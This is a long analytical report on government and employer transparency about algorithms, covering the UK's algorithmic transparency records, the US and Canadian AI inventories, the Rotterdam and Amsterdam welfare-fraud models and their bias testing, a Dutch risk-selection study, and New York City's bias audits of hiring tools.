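The government enforces the ATRS mainly through spending controls. In February 2025 it added the ATRS to the controls that departments must satisfy when they spend on digital technology. Under the new wording, quoted by PublicTechnology, buyers "must publish a record" for any algorithmic tool involved in decisions with public impact. By June, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), officials reviewing digital spending above certain thresholds were checking for compliance whenever a project was flagged as AI.

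A year later the requirement appeared weaker. When a member of parliament asked how the government enforced the standard, the minister replied in *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026) that before receiving funds, a team must commit to publishing a record. It is easier to promise a record than to publish one, and the government loses most of its leverage once it has paid. HM Treasury had mentioned work on checking whether teams kept this commitment when the finished service was assessed, but it was still developing the method.

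The control also misses tools that are already running and need no new money, and tools that cost less than the threshold. Murray named no fine, ban or other penalty for a department that fails to publish. The remaining deterrent is embarrassment, mostly in front of Parliament. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Committee of Public Accounts, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, complained that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust. It asked the technology department to report back on how well other departments were complying, and the government agreed.

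Ministers have resisted making the records a legal duty. When a member of the House of Lords proposed a bill on automated decisions by public authorities, the minister replied that the policy mandate was "sufficient to deliver meaningful transparency" (Jones, 2025, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*). The number of records later grew without a statute, which gives her view some support. Campaigners base their case more on the records that are missing. A legal duty would give a claimant or a charity a stronger basis for asking a court to order publication, whereas the spending controls leave enforcement to other parts of the same government.

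### From 7 records to 136

The mandate had little visible effect in its first months. The government then published 14 records on a single day in December 2024, four days after the Lords debated the bill. The total reached 33 in January 2025. In May, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months. In July, the minister Clark (2025) gave a figure of more than 70 in *Public Sector*. In April 2026, *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reported 125. Tesseract Academy's *algorithmic transparency corpus*, also from 2026, contains 136 records from 73 public bodies.

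In November 2025, four months after Clark's answer, Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that public bodies had published "over 36" records, which does not fit the other official figures. The statement is true of any larger total, but the figure was probably out of date. Anyone could have checked the total by counting the records on the website.

The total includes both required and voluntary records. Of 36 records that the Government Digital Service published in the months before May 2025, 10 came from councils and devolved administrations, which the mandate does not cover. Camden Council in London, for instance, described a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent. The Met Office registered the supercomputer behind its weather forecasts. Another record covers a system that rates the risk of malpractice at garages that test vehicles, so that inspectors know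 which to visit. Each of these counts as one entry, as in the Dutch register.

### How many tools there are

Nobody knows how complete the repository is. Murray said in his February 2026 answer that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in use across government. He pointed to the ATRS when asked separately whether the government kept a register of its AI systems.

The best early evidence comes from a National Audit Office survey published in March 2024. Of 87 government bodies, 37% (about 32) had deployed AI, and 70% were piloting or planning it. Computer Weekly reports that 8 of 32 organisations answering the auditor's question about the ATRS said they were "always or usually compliant". The repository held seven records at the time. Unless some bodies shared a record, at least one of the eight had published nothing, so self-reported compliance was a poor guide to what the public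 could read. That body may have had no tools in scope, or it may have overstated its compliance.

The government later set a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025. The target did not cover the departments' agencies. In December 2025, the Government Digital Service announced that departments had met it, and that this gave "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

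That description goes too far. Departments drew up the list of tools themselves, so any tool they overlooked in March 2025 was missing from the repository too, and they could still meet the target in full. By December the list was nine months old, and departments had been adopting AI quickly in that time. It also left out agencies that do much of the government's direct work with the public, including running prisons and registering land. Departments did make real progress in finishing their own list, since they had published almost nothing two years earlier. But an independent count, like the one by the Dutch auditors, would be needed to judge how complete the repository is.

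Some tools have become public through routes other than the official repository. Public Law Project, a legal charity, runs its own register of automated tools in government, Tracking Automated Government, and in 2024 it referred ministers to that register for information missing from the official repository. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on a machine-learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to identify possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An internal analysis from February 2024 had found that the model selected people for investigation unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this finding from documents that the department released under the Freedom of Information Act.

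A month after that analysis, Public Law Project noted that the department still had no ATRS record for any tool. A candid record should have mentioned the disparities, because the template covers the risks a department has identified and what it has done about them. But the record would have been the department's own account, whereas the information request produced the analysis itself. Such requests depend on someone suspecting that a document exists, and even a record that only names a tool can help prompt that suspicion.

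### Do the records improve understanding and trust?

The government has presented public trust as one of the main reasons for the ATRS, and in June 2025 it promised to evaluate whether the records were strengthening that trust. The Government Digital Service lists this work as completed in March 2026. Its only description of the method is that it "analysed published records" to determine how well they increase public understanding and trust. It says the evaluation produced insights for future policy but doesn't say what they were. Because the government has announced no results, the evaluation cannot yet count as evidence for or against the scheme.

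The method would also need more explanation. Reading the records can show whether they are complete and clearly written, but not whether the public reads them or trusts the government more afterwards. To measure the effect on trust, researchers would have to show records to some people and compare their answers with those of people who had not seen any. Published visitor numbers would at least indicate whether people read the records.

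Early expectations were modest. BritainThinks thought that publishing the information might slightly increase understanding and trust, but called it "a very low engagement topic". Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data welcomes the ATRS but told the Open Government Partnership that it is not enough to earn trust in the government's use of AI. He wants politicians to explain what they mean by AI and to ask different communities what limits they would set. His better argument for the records is that campaign groups can use them to work out where the government uses algorithms and then tell everyone else. This benefit does not depend on the public reading the records, and an evaluation could test it by tracing how often journalists, lawyers and researchers have used them and what resulted.

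### The American and Canadian lists

Canada and the United States list a much broader range of AI systems, including many that play no part in decisions about members of the public. Canada opened its federal AI register in November 2025 with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Each entry covers what the system is for, who uses it, and whether the government or a supplier built it. The government presented the register as an early version that it would revise after consultation.

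The American inventory is older and has a legal basis. A 2020 presidential order, which Congress later reinforced by statute, requires most federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. Agencies describe each use and its stage of development, and must explain in more detail how they manage the risks of uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The combined inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries, over ten times the British total, though the comparison is loose because the two differ in scope.

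American auditors have also checked what agencies wrote. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only 5 of the 20 had supplied complete information for every entry. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their entries, and some had listed systems that were not AI.

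## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam gave journalists the models they had built to select welfare claimants for investigation, along with source code and test results. Hardly any other public body has released this much. Registers describe systems in the operator's words, whereas these releases let outsiders test the models. The testing took specialists months or years.

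### How Rotterdam ranked people on welfare

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. From 2017 the city ranked them with a machine learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, and investigated the roughly 1,000 with the highest scores. Some had to hand over bank statements, and others had a home visit during which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small mistakes could lead to a cut in benefits or a large repayment demand.

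*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the scoring worked. The model was a "gradient boosting machine", which combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people by up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns each person a number. Each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, and their combined output became a score between 0 and 1. The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, language skills and caseworkers' impressions, including remarks on people's appearance.

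The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, who were not a representative sample. It had chosen some of them at random, but investigated others because of anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at one group. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those checked at random. The data included only 52 people under 27, while a proportional sample would have had about 880. Age was still by far the most influential input, and being young raised the score.

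### The audit office's warning

Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, published its findings on the model in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021. According to the report, nobody could trace how the developers had settled ethical questions, and claimants could not properly find out what part the model had played when the city called them in. The auditors warned that low literacy might act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city's executive accepted all six of their recommendations.

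Four days after the report came out, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) drew on it when they asked the city council to halt the profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful. They wanted the city to help people on welfare with their paperwork instead.

Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. The city said it had changed the inputs four times and that its internal tests had found bias it could not remove. Later accounts, including Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and a chapter by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, credit journalists with ending the model in 2023, but by then the city had not used it for well over a year. Judging by the order of events, the auditors and the city's own testers deserve more of the credit.

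### What Rotterdam released and what slipped out

The journalists, from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the American technology magazine WIRED, published their findings in March 2023. Lighthouse Reports had spent nearly two years sending freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a working model.

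Rotterdam first chose to release the source code, a list of the model's inputs and their relative importance, its evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for its data scientists. After long and sometimes contentious negotiations, it also agreed to release the trained model.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts showing how each input was distributed. The journalists found the individual records in the code behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. After taking legal and privacy advice, they kept the records for their analysis and decided to delete them after publication. Feathers (2023) points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are far less forthcoming than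 Rotterdam, even leaving aside the accidental release.

The accident mattered a great deal because the journalists needed real records to see how the model scored real groups. Anyone with the model could have scored made-up people, but inventing thousands of plausible ones is difficult. Each has 315 characteristics, and the journalists found more than 130 rules linking them (a parent, for example, must have at least one child).

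### One characteristic at a time

Braun and colleagues ran two tests on each input, counting anyone in the top 10% of scores as high risk, as the city did. The first test compared groups as they appeared in the records, such as the shares of women and men counted as high risk. If the shares are equal, the model satisfies "statistical parity". A gap could arise because women in the data differ from men in other ways, such as age.

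The second test removed those other differences. For gender, the journalists made two copies of the dataset, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and left everything else unchanged. Each person then had two scores, and only gender could explain any difference between them.

The results for parents show why both tests were necessary. In the real records, parents' share of the high-risk group was about 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the ratio fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as having been in a relationship.

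Language had a more persistent effect. People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to get a high score as people who had, and still more than 1.5 times as likely when nothing else differed. About 20 inputs measured language. When the journalists changed the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to land in the high-risk group as people with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land there.

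Inputs can also reinforce each other, so the team built profiles that combined several of them. A mother with money problems was almost three times as likely to score high as a man with the opposite characteristics, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man.

These numbers show that the model treated groups differently, but not how often it was wrong about each group. To work that out, the journalists needed to know who had actually broken the rules. Although its release was unusually generous, the city withheld this information too, again citing privacy. The journalists therefore could not rule out that some of the groups with high scores did break the rules more often.

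The model performed poorly overall. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, and "better" refers to that rate, the model would find a breach in about 32%, and about two out of three investigations would find none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's performance chart for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since a fraud department would notice a 50% improvement, but the improvement is small for a system that uses so much personal information.

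The source code also included a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had never used this script, a fact that no register entry would have revealed.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said they matched its own tests. It had been open about a model it had already abandoned, but it declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

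Six journalists wrote up the method, and ten outside reviewers, most of them academics, checked it. Some of the conclusions required less elaborate methods. Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone who had examined the model's categories against the history of Dutch welfare could have identified the bias before the city started using it. The audit office warned about literacy two years before the journalists measured the effect of language, which supports this argument. But it is easier to put off acting on a warning that an input might cause bias than on a measured figure such as 2.2.

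### Amsterdam's case for trying

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid this kind of scandal. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents and code in early 2023, the city complied at once. Lighthouse investigated the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025.

Amsterdam had a reasonable case for Smart Check. Its caseworkers screened every welfare application and sent the suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the journalists that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". A better first screening would spare honest applicants needless investigations and catch mistakes before they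 grew into debts. The city projected that Smart Check could keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator, who would decide whether anything was wrong.

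### What the experts and the claimants said

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city says it also consulted Sennay Ghebreab of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, who pointed out that a model trained on past investigations can inherit the investigators' biases. The city's answer was to test for bias and correct it.

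Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, thought that testing could not solve the problem. He wrote that even if the city made the model fair to migrants overall, it could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. The smaller the group, he wrote, the harder the bias would be to detect. He also doubted that a government should use past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do.

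The people whom Smart Check would affect had a formal voice through the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Members' practical questions led the designers to cut the number of inputs and drop some that could cause bias, including age. The council thus improved the technical design, which is normally regarded as the experts' job.

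But the council rejected the project itself, writing in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check was meant to catch all incorrect applications, including honest mistakes, so that figure understates the share the city was looking for. The objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. Even a model that made equally few mistakes about every group would put every applicant under suspicion, and bias tests don't measure whether a city should do that.

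Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. The members did distrust the plan from the start, but they also had other priorities. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, endless paperwork and its general distrust of people on welfare. Their distrust of the plan is probably widespread. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that in a study of benefit recipients that used Smart Check as its example, even a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change recipients' basic rejection of it.

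The elected city council could have settled the question of purpose, but officials told its members about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it.

### Four ways to count unfairness

In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, figures for the model's first version show how much depends on the choice of measure.

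| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appeared unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but to Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate. Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate was too narrowly focused on efficiency.

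Because of this choice, the city could have reported equal burdens even while non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applications and 40% of the non-Dutch ones gave no reason for investigation. Only these applications could be wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would have had a 34% chance of a flag (13.7 ÷ 40.3), against 26% for Dutch ones.

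Tuning cannot remove this conflict if the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigation. It isn't certain that they do, because human reviewers decided which applications deserved investigation, a judgement the city admitted was subjective.

### Correcting the model

The city first tested the model under realistic conditions on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

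The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This strengthened the case for the model, because the caseworkers' decisions were biased too and nobody had been correcting them.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among non-Western applicants, cases that had deserved investigation counted for less, and cases that had not deserved it counted for more. The team did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the association between nationality and suspicion, and after retraining the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

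Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents had been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged before the correction, and that the correction widened the gap. The city's documents did not mention this side effect, and the city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### Why the city stopped the pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

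The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off suited the training data, in which more than half the cases had deserved investigation. Caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people, so that cut-off was too low for the population the model was used on. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising it would have been easy.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean 98 women wrongly flagged compared with 80 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. If it had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be a poor explanation. De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing.

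Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated the project's cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The national Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the city's earlier claims that it is fairer and more accurate than city staff.

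Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this too was a decision, and that it favoured a process with its own biases. The city has postponed a promised report on human bias several times. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the Participation Council had always pointed it out.

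The journalists' arrangement with Amsterdam may prove more useful than the city's model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals. The totals broke down results by eight ways of grouping people, at each stage of the project, before and after the correction. They gave the journalists the kind of error rates by group that Rotterdam had withheld, without exposing anyone's records.

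The method is slow, and Lighthouse Reports spent eight months on its tests. It also requires trust, because the city could have altered the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, but the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. An auditor with the power to inspect the computers would rely less on trust.

### The 2026 study of risk selection

In June 2026 the Dutch government sent parliament *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of how other public bodies use automated risk selection tools. The study follows the data protection authority's 2024 advice, which allows automated risk selection without a special law under five conditions. A public body must test its tool for discrimination beforehand and again periodically. An official must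 make a meaningful judgement before the selection has legal consequences for anyone. The selection must have no other serious effects, and the person concerned must be able to learn of the selection.

The study is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. They sent a questionnaire to 86 members of a network of public service providers and got 36 complete replies. Of the 50 organisations that answered the question of whether they used such tools, 11 did, 34 did not, and 5 did not know. The researchers invited municipalities to take part, but only one replied, so they dropped municipalities from the study. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether other cities have models like Rotterdam's.

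The researchers also interviewed staff at 11 organisations, many of which were still working out which risk selection tools they had. Most did not systematically check whether their tools had discriminatory results. One aimed for its selections to be right no more than half the time, because it believed a higher success rate would mean it was focusing too closely on certain groups. This is a poor safeguard, since Rotterdam's model was both inaccurate and biased. Another organisation took a better approach by mixing randomly chosen people into the list and hiding the scores from its staff, so that they would not approach a file with suspicion.

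Many of the organisations insisted that selection did not influence the final decision. The researchers found that the organisations gave no evidence for this, and wondered whether officials might judge a file more strictly if they know that a tool picked it. The researchers did not examine any tool in use.

The public bodies' own network, the Netwerk van Publieke Dienstverleners, accepted the findings in its *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), but called the tools essential and asked for time and, for now, no extra rules. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) largely agreed. In its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), it promised to make its guidance on algorithms auditable, study the open legal questions, develop methods for testing bias and help organisations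 share knowledge. It also stated that a meaningful human judgement always comes between selection and decision, a stronger claim than the interviews support.

The most promising of its plans is a test called the Selectiviteitsscan, which Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* describes. Public bodies often say that they cannot test for ethnic bias because they are not allowed to hold data on ethnicity. The scan links an agency's selections to records at the national statistics office, which holds data on migration background. The agency then learns how its tool treats each group without seeing anyone's details. The scan can also measure bias in selections made by people. The employee insurance agency has tried the scan on one of its tools, and the ministry is looking into what would be needed to offer it to the whole government.

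A better test would not answer the Participation Council's objection, which others still raise. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) draws on more than ten years of research to argue that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations in policing, welfare and migration. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination and racism, sees tensions between data-driven profiling and the principles of democracy and the rule of law. The government has promised the commission a separate reply.

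The ministry points to the data protection authority and the national human rights institute for oversight in the meantime, as they can act on complaints about discrimination. But the organisations in the study do not mention in their decisions that a tool helped select the case, so the people affected have little reason to complain about the tool.

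## New York City's published bias audits of hiring tools

Unlike the Dutch organisations, employers in New York City have to tell job candidates when they use certain automated hiring tools. They must also commission an independent bias audit of each tool every year and publish a summary. The city council passed these rules, known as Local Law 144, in late 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call the law the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

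In principle, the law combines expert review with publication, since a specialist audits the tool and anyone can read the result. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly polices deceptive sales practices, enforces it. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources from the administration that passed the law.

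### What employers have to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The department's rules define that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

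Suppose two companies buy the same program, which scores CVs out of 100. One interviews everybody who scores above 70, so it needs an audit. The other tells its recruiters to weigh the score and work experience equally, so it does not. An applicant could send both companies the same CV and get the same score, but the law would protect her at only one. She could not easily find out which, because each company judges for itself whether the law applies and does not have to report its decision.

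A company that decides it is covered must have an auditor examine the tool no more than a year before using it. The auditor must not have a financial stake in the company, although the company normally pays the auditor. The company must post a summary of the latest audit in a clear and conspicuous place on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

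DLA Piper says the notice informs candidates of a right to "opt out" by asking for another selection process. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Most people can therefore opt out only by not applying.

Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. The actual maximum is unclear because the law does not define whether a violation is one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. Candidates cannot sue under the law.

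### The impact ratio

The central figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 28% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. The ratio for men is 1 because they have the highest selection rate. Auditors must report the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

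The 0.70 falls below the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal agencies use to spot possible discrimination. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method is harming a group and as a reason to investigate further, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. With only 100 men and 100 women, a gap between 40% and 28% could still be due to chance.

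Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.10, and keep using the tool without violating this law. The department that enforces the audit requirement therefore has no power under Local Law 144 to act on the results. Discrimination law still applies, but other bodies enforce it, mainly the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the city's Commission on Human Rights.

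An impact ratio does not show how often a hiring tool rejects people who would have done the job well. Employers rarely find out about these errors, so the ratio may be the best figure available.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them outright. For these tools, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The employer follows the rules by publishing a ratio of 1. But if it interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are men and 70 are women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 7% ÷ 13%, or about 0.54.

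### Searching 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested what a determined job seeker could find. In October and November 2023 they trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job listings for audits and notices, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They drew the 391 employers at random from a longer list, mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

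The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Employers put the documents in website footers, drop-down menus and lists of legal disclaimers. Students often clicked through many pages without finding an audit, and the average search for one covered 19 pages. When students thought they had found an audit report, they were right 31% of the time. Many of the other documents were privacy notices, diversity statements or audits of something else.

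The researchers found no published audit for about 95% of employers, but they did not conclude that all of these employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use an automated hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has hidden in a hard-to-find part of its website or chosen not to publish. Only some of these are violations, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

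The researchers also had Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits the students had missed, and one said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported similar caution among other employers.

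The law's largest effect might be that employers stop using these tools. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change things by making employers ask whether they need them. Dropping the tools would reduce algorithmic bias in hiring, but it is unclear whether it would reduce discrimination, because employers do not have to measure the bias of the human recruiters who take over, whereas Amsterdam measured the bias of its caseworkers.

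### Why the published figures looked good

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, or employers may be withholding unfavorable audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

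An employer with bad figures has a sensible reason to withhold them. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants and the federal commission evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fine for not publishing. An employer that publishes nothing risks only that fine, and only if the city notices. The law gives employers who publish honestly no protection from lawsuits, so an employer with bad figures is more likely to be penalized for publishing them than for withholding them.

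### Collecting 116 audits

A team of six spent hundreds of hours over 18 months trying to find every audit produced under the law. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, who included researchers from several universities and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, published the analysis in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law does not cover all of that software.

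The search took a long time because the city keeps no central collection of the audits. The team looked through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites, and finding one report by an auditor often led to others. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, erasing the old figures, so the team began saving permanent copies. The team could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool is in use.

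Basic facts were often missing from the audits. In 86% of them, the team could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, the team could not tell which jobs the tool was for, and in a few it could not identify the auditor.

The data behind the ratios had worse problems. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of tools sold by HireVue, a hiring software company. Each employer may set its own cut-off score, so readers can learn little from a shared result about how any one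 of them treats applicants.

Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some used fake applicants whose scores came from a random number generator rather than the tool, so the results will be roughly equal for every group whatever the tool does. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

### What the audits can show about discrimination

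Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, but most of the difference could come from counting audits instead of individual ratios. The earlier study's 13 distinct reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). This is only a rough reconciliation, because real ratios are not independent and the later study covers more audits. Still, an employer and a critic could both quote accurate figures from similar audits and leave opposite impressions.

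All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a tool selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The other 59% had no clear pattern.

Auditors also disagreed about how to calculate seemingly simple ratios. A ratio cannot exceed 1 if its denominator is the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors had different ideas about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules also let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which mostly removed Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives from the results.

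The most serious obstacle was that many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. At least some applicants were left out for this reason in 83% of the audits, and in several audits more applicants were left out than counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a ratio could move if all the omitted applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are omitted, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*).

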